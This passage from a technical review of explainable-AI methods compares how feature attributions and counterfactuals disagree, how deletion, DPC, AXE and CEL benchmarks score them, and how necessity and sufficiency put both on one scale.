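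Agreement on images ranged from the strongest in the comparison to some of the weakest. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of each picture (superpixels), had a rank correlation of 0.8977 and a feature agreement of 0.9535. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between IG and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units may matter, but their comparison can't confirm this because the methods differ as well as the units. Summing each gradient map over the same superpixels would separate the two effects. Rank correlation is also hard to achieve across tens of thousands of pixels, since two maps could both highlight a dog and still order the individual pixels very differently.

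### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

For the survey, Krishna and colleagues recruited 25 participants, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, including 12 of the earlier interviewees. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions on COMPAS, with a bar for each of the seven features. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers did not pick the cases at random, so that percentage doesn't estimate how often methods conflict. According to the main text, they picked cases with high disagreement, but according to an appendix, they picked the case with the highest rank correlation for each pair.

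The survey is more informative about how people choose. In conflicts that included KernelSHAP, participants chose it 66.7% of the time, whereas they chose Gradient × Input in only 7.0% of its conflicts. Across all conflicts, they answered "it depends" 38% of the time. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method had a better theory or a more recent paper (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
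- LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data (23%).

The first and third reasons would lead to the same choice whatever the explanations showed. Intuition depends on the explanation, but it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. One participant noted that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. If the model did rely on those two features, someone who preferred the more intuitive explanation would miss the problem.

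Nineteen participants also answered questions about disagreement in their own work, and 14 of them had encountered it. Seven of the 14 used personal rules, such as picking a favorite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no clear way to resolve the conflict, and two proposed measuring how faithful the explanations were. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use ad hoc rules or are unsure what to do, combines the first two groups, which make up 12 of the 14 people. This is enough to show that the problem exists but not to estimate how common it is.

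### Different models behind the same prediction

Attributions can also differ because they describe different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used SHAP throughout and varied the model. The study trained four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest) and one linear model (logistic regression) on each of 24 data sets. It then compared their attributions only on the test cases where all five models gave the same label, which made up 68.3% of test cases on average.

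Of 93,510 comparisons between two models, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. On 20 of the data sets, 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of the top three features, but only 8.0% had none of the three in common. About 69% shared one or two.

Even a partial difference between attributions can matter to the person concerned. For some COMPAS defendants whom both models labeled high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in XGBoost's attribution but age in logistic regression's. In census income data, XGBoost's top features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would see a warning sign only in the logistic regression list.

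Thackshanaramana attributes the difference mainly to interactions. In a linear model with weight w_j on feature j, the SHAP score is

φ_j = w_j (x_j − average of x_j)

so it depends on no other feature's value. If education raises income more for people with long experience, a tree model can learn this, and its score for education will then depend on experience too. A linear model can't represent the interaction, so it spreads the weight over education, experience and any features correlated with them. In the study, two tree models had an average rank correlation of 0.676, compared with 0.415 for a tree model and logistic regression.

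Two conflicting explanations can both be correct. Two models can assign a defendant risks of 51% and 99% and both return "high-risk", but SHAP usually divides up the underlying score rather than the label, so its attributions can differ even when the labels match. If a court uses the logistic regression, the XGBoost attribution may accurately describe a model that the court doesn't use. An auditor can run both methods on both models to find out whether a conflict comes from the model, the method, or both. The model matters if the same method gives different results on the two models, and the method matters if the two methods give different results on the same model.

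The study does not completely separate differences between models from differences between explanation methods. It used TreeSHAP for the tree models but KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and these can differ in how they mask absent features and in which version of the output they explain. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five data sets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement was 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME fitting a linear model in every case, which hides some of the differences between models. But LIME also treats both kinds of model the same way, so some of the larger SHAP gap could come from using TreeSHAP for one kind and KernelSHAP for the other.

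Thackshanaramana's central evidence is a controlled experiment in which all the models had the same training data. Two XGBoost models trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average rank correlation of 0.369. The perfect agreement is less informative than it looks, because changing the seed probably just reproduces the same model. XGBoost doesn't randomly sample rows or features with its default settings, which the main study used.

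Neural networks also complicate the claim that the type of model determines the explanation. Explanations from pairs of networks had an average rank correlation of 0.552, only slightly higher than the 0.525 between linear and tree models. Thackshanaramana suspects that networks reach different solutions depending on their random starting values and the order of training, and acknowledges that the theory doesn't cover this.

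The study also proposes a reliability score for each case, the average rank correlation between the attributions of all the models that agree on the label. When the score for four models was above 0.7, the fifth model's attribution agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. These figures come from the same data used to set the thresholds. The score predicts whether another model would get a similar explanation, which is useful to someone still choosing a model, but it does not measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model in use.

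### Whether agreement shows correctness

Two methods can agree because both have identified what the model relies on, or because both make the same assumption. Take a model with two pixels whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let its output be

f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁)x₂

A model that takes two pixels as input outputs 1 when the first is black and the second is white. For this input, one-at-a-time removal, Shapley values, IG and Gradient × Input all return (0, 1) with an all-black reference. The first pixel gets no credit because it matches the reference, even though turning it white would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The plain gradient, which uses no reference, returns (−1, 1) and so shows that the first pixel matters. The other four methods correctly attribute the change in output relative to the black reference, but their agreement does not mean that the model ignores the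 first pixel.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose conditions that would rule out some kinds of uninformative agreement. Methods with the same goal should give the same explanation for the same model or decision, and different explanations for different ones. The second condition matters because a method may produce similar explanations regardless of the model. They cite earlier experiments in which most saliency methods produced very similar maps for a trained network and for one with random weights. Two such methods could agree closely without revealing anything about the trained network.

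Schuster and Boge would therefore test each method alone before comparing methods. A method should give similar explanations for similar cases and distinct explanations for distinct ones, though different decisions can occasionally have the same explanation. They treat these conditions as necessary for trust but not as proof that an explanation is correct.

The requirement that methods with "the same goal" agree is too strong if the phrase means only that both explain an individual decision. Removal and Shapley values both do that, yet they differ on the three-feature classifier. The requirement makes more sense when the methods also use the same references, masking and treatment of interactions. However, methods that have more of these choices in common are also more likely to share an error.

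A developer can also create agreement by changing the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks to minimize

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

where λ sets the importance of agreement relative to accuracy. The disagreement term falls as the plain gradient and IG become more strongly correlated, both in their raw scores and in their ranks. On housing data, with λ = 0.5, the two methods put 96% of feature pairs in the same order on unseen cases, up from 87% for an ordinary network. SmoothGrad and LIME also rose from 56% to 79%, although the training did not use either of them. The networks lost some accuracy (less than two percentage points on a data set about electricity) but remained more accurate than linear models on all three data sets.

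Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that the training may make the model more nearly linear. An easy way to make IG match the gradient at the input is to keep the gradient constant along IG's whole path. If so, the new model may be easier to explain, because it has fewer curves and interactions for the methods to treat differently. But this doesn't make explanations of the original model any more accurate. Agreement also stops being an independent check once a developer has trained for it. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that agreement doesn't by itself make a model more interpretable, though they think it may justify more trust in the explanations.

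Agreement can still be useful evidence. Schuster and Boge argue that when methods prone to different errors reach the same result, it is less likely to be an artifact of any one method. The strength of this evidence depends on how independent the errors are. Suppose that one of seven features matters most, and that each of two methods identifies it 60% of the time. If the methods err independently and their errors are spread evenly over the other six features, both are right in 36% of cases and both name the same wrong feature in about 2.7%. So when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree but are right only 60% of the time.

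By this reasoning, the strongest agreement that Krishna and colleagues found is not the most informative. SmoothGrad is an average of plain gradients, so its agreement with Vanilla Gradients adds little evidence. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to altered inputs, so their close agreement on images could partly reflect that shared procedure. Agreement between SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP would be stronger evidence because they use different information about the model, but how much stronger is unknown. Schuster and Boge note that existing studies show only that failures of agreement or stability undermine trust. They add that measuring how well agreement predicts correctness would require benchmarks with a known correct explanation.

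## Automated benchmarks within one type of explanation

For most models, nobody has a correct explanation to use as a standard, so automated benchmarks check explanations against the model itself. If a counterfactual removes two debts from a refused loan application, the benchmark runs the model on the changed application and checks whether the model approves it. If an attribution ranks income first, the benchmark changes income and checks whether the output moves more than when other features are changed. A computer can run thousands of such checks without a human reader.

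A benchmark can check the counterfactual exactly by running the model on it, because the counterfactual is itself an input. Checking the attribution is less exact, because the benchmark's designers have to choose what to change income to, and which method scores best depends on that choice.

### The deletion test

Most comparisons of attribution methods use some version of the deletion test, which has four steps:

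1. Rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with a filler value, such as 0 or the average color of the data set, and record the model's output.
3. Replace the second feature as well, record the output again, and continue until nothing of the original input remains.
4. Plot the output against the number of replaced features and compute the area under the curve.

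If the ranking is good, the output falls early and the area is small. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, write the area as a sum over all d features:

Deletion = Σ_i f(x with its i highest-ranked features replaced), for i = 1, …, d

The insertion test instead starts with an input made entirely of filler and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a larger area under the curve is better.

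The earlier linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 8 at the input (1, 5). The gradient ranks x₁ first, and Gradient × Input ranks x₂ first. With 0 as the filler, removing x₁ first gives outputs of 5 and then 0, for a total of 5. Removing x₂ first gives 3 and then 0, for a total of 3. Gradient × Input scores better because its total is lower.

The deletion test uses only the order of the features, so it can't distinguish explanations that differ only in the sizes of the values they assign. On the three-feature classifier, for example, removal and Shapley values rank the features in the same order, so they get the same deletion score.

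### Filler values and unnatural images

The filler is supposed to represent missing information, but a network processes a black patch, for example, as part of the image. To test how much this matters, Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images, using ResNet-50, a common image classifier. They varied only the filler. Some fillers added noise, some used a single value such as zero or the mean, some averaged or shuffled the nearby pixels, and some kept part of the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods changed substantially from one filler to another, so a researcher could choose a filler that favors a particular method.

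The problem occurs even in linear models. For these, Picard and colleagues prove that a zero filler gives the best possible deletion score to Gradient × Input, IG, occlusion and RISE, a method that masks random parts of the image. They also state that adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature makes the plain gradient and SmoothGrad optimal. This second claim has the wrong sign and would be correct if the test subtracted the noise. In the example above, adding noise raises x₁ by 0.5 on average and so raises the output by 1.5, but a lower output scores better. Perturbing x₁ first, which is the gradient's order, gives 9.5 + 10 = 19.5, which is worse than the 8.5 + 10 = 18.5 from perturbing x₂ first. Subtracting the noise gives 12.5 with x₁ first and 13.5 with x₂ first. The best method therefore still depends on how the test perturbs features, because the gradient's order wins with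 subtracted noise and loses with zeros.

A filler can also produce images unlike anything in the training data. If the test covers a photograph of a dog with black dots and the network's output falls, the network may have lost the pixels it relied on, or it may respond unpredictably to dotted photographs. One remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), trains a new model on the altered images so that they are no longer unusual. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, 2020) note that ROAR takes a lot of computing power and can score only a method as a whole, not a single saliency map. ROAR also evaluates the explanations on a different model from the one they describe.

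Picard and colleagues measured how unnatural each altered image was by its distance from the nearest ordinary image in the network's internal representation. Most of the deletion score came from the first few steps, while the images were still fairly normal. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, which may explain why changing the filler affected insertion rankings much less than deletion rankings. Every insertion run starts from a very unnatural image, so the test mainly rewards methods that restore something recognizable in a few steps. Its stable rankings are therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

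Fillers that removed more information also made the images less normal. This trade-off also applies to generative models, which can fill in a realistic replacement. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "husky" because of snow in the background. The test removes the snow first because it is the most important information, but the generative model puts it back to match the rest of the snowy scene.

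Picard and colleagues propose a filler tailored to each network, an image optimized so that the input to the network's last layer is zero. It removed more information than the standard fillers while staying closer to the training data. They judged fillers by these two properties because a good filler should have them, but they did not show that using their filler makes the ranking of methods more accurate. They also tested an earlier remedy, subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, and found that the rankings still depended on the filler.

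### Disagreement among the tests

A deletion test can also remove the lowest-ranked features first. A good ranking then keeps the output high for as long as possible. The same methods should do well in both versions. Tomsett and colleagues checked this in 2020 with a small image classifier and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using the classifier.

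The two versions gave nearly opposite results. When the test removed the highest-ranked pixels first, Gradient × Input did best if an average color replaced them, and SHAP did best if random colors replaced them. When it removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition did best, and Gradient × Input did worst.

Tomsett and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat color, and painting these over with the average color removes little that the classifier needs. The second is that Gradient × Input and SHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, so the test removes these pixels first instead of the ones that matter least. The classifier was already at least 99% confident on 59% of the images, so its output could hardly rise when these pixels were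 removed. On about 1,600 images where it was less confident, both methods did better than random.

Averages over many images also hid large differences in how the methods ranked on individual images. Krippendorff's alpha measures how consistently a test ranks the methods from one image to the next, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and many were below 0.2. The method with the best average score may therefore not give the best map for a particular image.

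Tomsett and colleagues used one model and warned against generalizing from it. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, later ran a broader comparison of 14 metrics. They applied nine attribution methods to two ImageNet classifiers and one CIFAR-10 classifier, with 2,000 images from each data set. They also included three dummy methods that ignore the classifier:

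- a random map
- an edge detector
- a fixed blob in the center of the image

Six of the 14 metrics measured faithfulness, and no two of these six ranked the methods in significantly similar ways on all the models and data sets. None of the six consistently ranked all three dummies near the bottom. The deletion test gave the random map a good rank on ResNet-50, as did Selectivity, a version of the test that removes square patches instead of single pixels. Another metric, which checks whether the output rises steadily as the test adds more important features, ranked the blob best on one data set and worst on another.

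Some of these results are less damaging than they look. Photographers usually put the subject in the middle, so a central blob may cover many of the pixels that the classifier uses. The random map's success is a more serious problem. It probably scores well because deleting scattered pixels spoils the texture of the whole picture, which lowers the output whether or not those pixels mattered.

Selectivity also shows that a stable test can be wrong. Stassin and colleagues compared rankings across four fillers using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau stayed above 0.85 for Selectivity and sometimes fell below 0.2 for the ordinary deletion test, but both tests gave the random map good scores.

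The other eight metrics measured different properties, and the dummies did well on some of them. The blob never changes, so it scored best on two of the three tests of stability under small changes to the input. The random map did well on a test where maps score higher if they change when the network's weights do, because it changes every time. A high score on one of these metrics means little unless the explanation is also faithful.

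### Tests for gradients and tests without synthetic inputs

Each test tends to favor attributions that share its assumptions. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in general terms. If a metric measures how well an explanation predicts the model's outputs on synthetic inputs near x, then a method defined to minimize the metric's error will score best by definition. LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient each score best for a particular choice of synthetic inputs, which is Han and colleagues' result in reverse.

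One response is to adapt the test to what an attribution method measures. The ordinary deletion test replaces features with a reference value, which suits methods such as IG that also compare the input with a reference. The plain gradient uses no reference and describes only how the model's output changes when a feature increases slightly. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) shows that on linear models the ordinary test rates the gradient barely above random scores, even though the gradient describes a linear model's local behavior perfectly.

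Part of the problem is that deleting an important input can raise the output. Take f = 3x₁ + x₂ again, now at (−1, 1), where the output is −2. The gradient correctly ranks x₁ first. Replacing x₁ with 0 raises it from −1 to 0, so the output rises by 3, as the gradient implies. But the deletion test gives a better score when the output falls, so this step counts against the gradient.

Directed Prediction Change (DPC) corrects the sign at each step:

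DPC = sign(score of the feature) × sign(change in the feature) × (change in the output)

The result is positive when the output moves in the direction the score implied. In the example, the step for x₁ gives (+)(+)(+3) = 3, and the step for x₂, which falls from 1 to 0, gives (+)(−)(−1) = 1. The two values are now in the same order as the gradient's scores.

Iselborn and colleagues tested DPC on credit records and images of skin lesions, using a linear model and a neural network for each, and seven attribution methods in a total of 4,744 configurations. On the linear models, the gradient now scored substantially better than the other methods. They also tested IG without the step that multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference, which leaves only averaged gradients. For the neural networks, the ordinary test consistently gave the full version of IG a better score, while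 DPC gave the version without this step a better score, although the effect was weaker on images.

The main alternative for gradients is Infidelity, which makes many small random changes to the input and compares the resulting change in output with the change the attribution predicts. Infidelity needed about 640 model runs per explanation to give a reliable figure, while DPC needed 40. On the skin images, the median running time was 5,714 seconds for Infidelity and 577 seconds for DPC. DPC also gives the same result every time.

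The two metrics agreed only moderately. A good explanation has low Infidelity and high DPC, so the correlation should be strongly negative. Without LIME, it ranged from −0.42 to −0.71. Across the many versions of LIME, it ranged from −0.83 to +0.70. Iselborn and colleagues attribute the unexpected results to weaknesses in Infidelity, which gave many versions nearly identical scores. If they are right, Infidelity can't also be used as independent confirmation of DPC.

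DPC accounts for the direction in which each feature moves but not for how far it moves. At the earlier input (1, 5), the steps for x₁ and x₂ give 3 and 5, because x₂ moves further to reach 0. The gradient ranks x₁ first, so even on a linear model its order isn't always the best under DPC. Iselborn and colleagues standardized their data, which reduces such differences between features, and they suggest replacing the jump to a filler with small local changes. They acknowledge that the test is less accurate on images, where each step changes many pixels at once and the directions of those changes can conflict.

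Rawal and colleagues propose a more radical response, AXE, which scores attributions on tabular data using real cases instead of synthetic inputs. For each case, AXE takes the n features with the largest scores and finds the k real cases most similar on those features alone. It then guesses the model's output for the original case from the model's outputs for these neighbors. AXE's score is the share of correct guesses.

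They illustrate this with four clusters of points centered at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is positive. For the point (2, 2), an explanation that names x₁ leads to neighbors from the two clusters on the right, all with output 1, so the guess is correct. An explanation that names x₂ leads to neighbors from the two upper clusters, where half the outputs are 0, so the guess is no better than chance. A perturbation test would add noise to x₁ and measure how much the output changes. The measured change is 0 for both explanations until the noise is large enough to make x₁ negative, and by then many of the altered points lie where there are no real data.

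AXE did well at detecting *fairwashing*, in which a developer disguises a discriminatory model so that explanations from LIME or SHAP don't reveal the discrimination. Rawal and colleagues recreated ten such models on data about loans and crime. Each based its decisions on a protected feature such as race or gender, but LIME or SHAP named a harmless feature instead. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten cases, giving correct explanations at least 0.955 and false ones at most 0.765. A test that perturbs the feature an explanation ranks highest succeeded in seven cases, and one that perturbs the lowest-ranked feature succeeded in three. AXE has an advantage here because the attack hides the discrimination on synthetic inputs, which AXE never uses.

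Because AXE avoids synthetic inputs, it rewards features that predict the output, whether or not the model uses them. The earlier model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, on data where the two are always equal. An explanation that names x₂ gets a perfect AXE score, since cases with the same x₂ always have the same output. If a lending model used postal codes and these closely tracked race, AXE might not show which one the model relied on. AXE also ignores the signs of the scores, so an explanation in which a bankruptcy hurt an application would score the same as one in which it helped.

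### Why this class, or why not that one?

All these tests assume that the question is why the model gave a certain output. A person may instead want to know why the model labeled a photograph "sports car" rather than "convertible". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of question pointwise and the second contrastive. It also separates questions about a single class ("Why a husky?") from questions about a group of classes ("Why a dog?").

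Suppose the wheels in the photograph add 3 to the scores of both "sports car" and "convertible", while the fixed roof adds 1 to "sports car" and subtracts 1 from "convertible". A pointwise map for "sports car" gives the wheels 3 and the roof 1. A contrastive map, which explains the difference between the two scores, gives the wheels 0 and the roof 2. Both are correct, but they rank the two regions in opposite orders. An ordinary deletion test on the "sports car" score would rate the contrastive map as worse. A saliency map is therefore easy to misread and impossible to score fairly unless it is labeled with the score, or the difference between scores, that it explains.

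Elisha and colleagues propose four metrics, each for a different question. To compute each one, they black out the most important 10% of the image, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and average the effect on the model's probabilities.

| Question | What the metric measures as the regions disappear |
|---|---|
| Why a sports car and not a convertible? | the lead of "sports car" over "convertible", after removing what favors "convertible" |
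| Why a sports car and not another car? | the fall in "sports car" and the rise in the other car classes |
| Why a car? | the average fall across all the car classes |
| Why a car and not a truck? | the fall in the car classes and the rise in the truck classes |

They tested five methods on convolutional networks and five on transformers, adapting the methods to each question where necessary. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which extends IG to a network's inner layers, was in both groups and came first on all four metrics. The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet are typical. The first column shows the ordinary deletion test, where lower is better. CDROP is an older contrastive metric.

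| Method | Deletion | CDROP | Why A and not B? | Why this group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 11.41 | 7.85 | 25.07 | 46.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.73 | 8.15 | 22.64 | 42.58 |
| Score-CAM | 14.59 | 8.40 | 22.10 | 41.66 |
| SHAP | 20.29 | 5.63 | 15.91 | 33.16 |
| IG | 18.45 | 7.54 | 13.48 | 27.64 |

The new metrics rank the methods almost as the deletion test does, except that Grad-CAM swaps places with Score-CAM and SHAP with IG. The distinction between the questions is sound, but these results don't show that it changes the choice of method much. Three of the paper's authors also developed IIA. When CDROP ranked IIA third, Elisha and colleagues took this as evidence of a flaw in CDROP, partly because IIA's maps look focused. That argument uses IIA to evaluate a metric that is supposed to evaluate IIA. They do report that the trends held with other fillers, including blur and noise, which removes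 the possible objection that the results depend on the filler.

### Four measures of a counterfactual

Counterfactual benchmarks don't need to rank features or choose a filler. They start with a changed input and ask how good it is. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, use four measures:

- *Validity* is the share of counterfactuals for which the model gives the desired output.
- *Proximity* is the distance between the counterfactual and the original input, with smaller distances being better. For numerical features, it is the ordinary straight-line distance after rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1. For mixed data, the measure also counts the categories that changed.
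- *Sparsity* is the fraction of features that changed, so a lower number is better.
- *Plausibility* is how well the counterfactual fits the real data. A statistical model estimates how probable such an input would be, and the score is the logarithm of that estimate.

Proximity and sparsity can conflict. Doubling someone's income changes only one feature, but it may move the input farther than small changes to ten features would. Plausibility can conflict with both. In the three-feature classifier, when a = b = c = 1, one counterfactual sets a to 0 and the other sets both b and c to 0. If 1 in 1,000 real inputs with output 0 has only b and c equal to 1, and 1 in 5 has only a equal to 1, the first counterfactual is closer and sparser but the second is more plausible.

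| Measure | Set a to 0 | Set b and c to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | valid | valid |
| Proximity (distance) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Sparsity | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Plausibility (log probability) | −6.9 | −1.6 |

Both counterfactuals are true of the model, but the first is closer and changes fewer features, while the second describes a far more ordinary case. Of the four measures, only validity tests a claim about what the model does, and running the model once is enough to check it. The other three help people choose among valid counterfactuals, and the right choice depends on the purpose. A refused applicant may want the fewest changes, while a bank that gives advice may care more about whether the counterfactual resembles a real person.

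A counterfactual can score well on validity and proximity and still be useless to most readers. For example, an image classifier may change its label after an invisible change to a few pixels. This is one reason newer methods also aim for plausibility.

### What a counterfactual benchmark holds fixed

Earlier studies of counterfactual methods often used different data splits, models, preprocessing and metric definitions, so a method could appear better because of its experimental setup. CEL is a software library and benchmark that holds these constant. It contains 18 data sets, 13 for classification and five for predicting a number, which range in size from 178 wines to 93,888 loans. Ten of its 14 methods produce a counterfactual for one input, two look for changes that work across a whole data set, and two look for changes that work across groups of similar cases.

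For each data set, Furman and colleagues chose a target class and tried to move every test case outside that class into it. They repeated this on five splits with both a linear model and a neural network. When the model predicted a number rather than a class, they aimed to raise the prediction by 20% of its range and measured validity as the average distance from that goal.

CEL reports that most of the methods for single inputs achieved perfect validity. Validity can therefore identify a method that fails, but it can't rank the methods that work. Those have to be compared on proximity, sparsity and plausibility, which CEL reports separately instead of combining into one score. To pick a single best method, a reader has to decide how much extra distance to accept for a more realistic case.

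The choices that CEL holds constant can still favor particular methods. It measures plausibility by estimating the probability of each counterfactual with a normalizing flow, a type of neural network. PPCEF, one of the methods compared, also uses a flow to generate its counterfactuals, and Furman and colleagues cite the PPCEF paper as their reason for choosing this estimator. PPCEF may well produce realistic cases, but a different estimator would test that more fairly. Rawal and colleagues identified a similar problem in attribution tests. The published results are also averaged over the linear model and the neural network, so they would not show whether a method works well on only one of them.

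The ranking of methods can also depend on the target class. The three-feature classifier outputs 1 for three of its eight possible inputs and 0 for the other five. A simple method that can change only one feature always succeeds when it starts from output 1, because setting a to 0 is enough. Starting from output 0, it succeeds for four of the five inputs but fails at a = b = c = 0, where two features have to change. The simple method therefore ties with a more flexible one at 100% validity when the target is 0, but scores only 80% and ranks below it when the target is 1. CEL uses one target class per data set and, when there are more than two classes, a single pair of them. A ranking from one direction may not hold in the other, so a benchmark should report both.

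The 14 methods also differ in what they explain, even when the setup is held constant. Amgoud and Cooper's axioms distinguish counterfactuals about a single input from those about the system's overall reasoning. A method that finds one change for a whole data set will usually need a larger change than a method that treats each person individually, because the same change has to work for many people. Its worse proximity then results from the task rather than from a defect in the method. CEL divides its methods into individual, group and data-set categories, so readers can account for this by comparing methods only within each category.

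### The two lists of metrics side by side

The metrics for attributions and counterfactuals sometimes have similar names, but few of them measure the same thing.

| Property | Attributions | Counterfactuals | Same meaning for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the model | deletion, insertion, DPC, AXE | validity | No. The first four test scores or rankings, and validity tests one output. |
| Brevity | how concentrated the scores are | fraction of features changed | Only if a cutoff turns the scores into a list of features |
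| Distance from the input | none | proximity | No. An attribution has no changed input. |
| Realism | a requirement for the test's altered inputs | plausibility | No. One concerns the test, the other the explanation. |
| Stability | how much the scores change for a similar input | how much the counterfactual changes for a similar input | The idea is the same, but the units differ. |
| Running time | seconds per explanation | seconds per explanation | Yes |

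Running time is the only measure in the table that can be compared across both types of explanation without adjustment. The number of features can be compared once someone decides how many of an attribution's top-ranked features to count, but that decision largely determines the result. Stability makes sense for both types, but a change of 0.1 in a set of scores isn't comparable to a change of 0.1 in a proposed income.

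None of the three tests whether an explanation is faithful. The faithfulness metrics, as they stand, can't be used on both types of explanation, because a deletion test needs a ranking and a validity test needs a complete changed input. A metric for both would have to use something both types provide, such as a set of named features, and test what happens to the output when those features change or stay fixed.

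## Measuring attributions and counterfactuals on one scale

An evaluator can run the same two tests on the features that a counterfactual changes and on those that an attribution ranks highest. To measure necessity, the evaluator changes these features and checks whether the output flips. To measure sufficiency, the evaluator holds them fixed, varies the others and checks whether the output stays the same. Mothilal and colleagues based both tests on Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which defines when one particular event caused another.

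### From causes to scores

The simplest definition is the *but-for cause*. A feature's value is a but-for cause of the output if changing it alone changes the output. The three-feature classifier outputs 1 when a = 1 and at least one of b and c is 1. At the input a = b = c = 1, the value a = 1 is a but-for cause, but b = 1 is not, because c = 1 keeps the output at 1 when b changes.

Mothilal and colleagues define an *actual cause* more broadly, by allowing some of the other features to be set to new values first. If c is set to 0, the output depends on b, so b = 1 is also an actual cause. All three values are causes by this definition, which doesn't help rank them, so the score for counterfactuals uses but-for causes.

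To turn these yes-or-no verdicts into scores, Mothilal and colleagues count over many inputs. Let S be the named features, s their values in the input, and y* the model's output for that input:

α = Pr( S = s is a cause of y* | S = s and y = y* )

β = Pr( y = y* | S ← s )

The necessity score, α, covers the inputs that have both the named values and the same output. With but-for causes, it is the proportion of these inputs for which changing only the named features can flip the output. The sufficiency score, β, is how often the model gives the output y* when the evaluator sets the named features to s, whatever the rest of the input contains. The arrow in β denotes setting the features this way.

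The scores below assume that all eight inputs to the classifier are equally likely. By symmetry, c has the same scores as b, and the pair a and c has the same scores as the pair a and b.

| Named features | Necessity α | Sufficiency β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3/4 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b and c | 1 | 1/2 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four inputs with a = 1 get output 1, and changing a flips the output for all three. With no features fixed, three of the eight inputs get output 1, so a β of 1/2 is only slightly better than naming no features.

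The one-at-a-time removal attribution, (1, 0, 0), gives weight only to a, while one of the two minimal counterfactuals changes b and c. On this scale they tie on necessity, and the attribution scores higher on sufficiency. The result also depends on which inputs the evaluator counts. At the given input alone, a has necessity 1 and b has necessity 0. The necessity of b rises to 1/2 only because α also covers the input a = b = 1, c = 0.

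Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactual methods target α, while LIME and SHAP target β. The claim fits LIME well, because when a feature is 0 or 1, a linear regression estimates how much higher β is for the feature's actual value than for the other value. In the classifier, this difference is 3/4 − 0 = 3/4 for a and 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 for b, the same coefficients that a linear fit with equal weights gave earlier. The claim fits SHAP less well, because the Shapley calculation mixes sufficiency with necessity. A feature added first gets credit if it is enough alone, which is a form of sufficiency, and a feature added last gets credit if the output would flip without it, which is but-for necessity.

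### Testing an attribution with counterfactuals

Computing α exactly is usually infeasible, so Mothilal and colleagues used two counterfactual generators to estimate it. One, based on earlier work by Wachter and colleagues, searches for a nearby input with a different output. The other, DiCE, searches for several at once and favors sets that differ from each other. Both can work with a restricted set of features, which makes the following test possible:

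1. Take the feature that LIME or SHAP ranks first, second or third.
2. Request between one and eight different counterfactuals that change only this feature. Its necessity is the share of the requested counterfactuals that the generator finds.
3. Lock the feature at its actual value and let all the others change. Its sufficiency is the generator's success rate without the lock minus its success rate with the lock.

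They ran the test on 200 cases from each of three data sets. Adult-Income has eight features for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, LendingClub has eight for predicting whether a borrower repays a loan, and German-Credit has 20 for predicting credit risk.

The top features mostly had low necessity and sufficiency. On German-Credit, none had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%, while the 17 features outside the top three together produced almost every counterfactual requested. Sufficiency was close to 0 on German-Credit and Adult-Income, and with DiCE it was below 20% on LendingClub. LendingClub had one dominant feature, the grade the company gives each loan, which LIME ranked first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. When the generator had to find only one counterfactual, changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough. Higher-ranked features tended to have higher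 necessity, except the feature LIME ranked second on Adult-Income, which was usually education.

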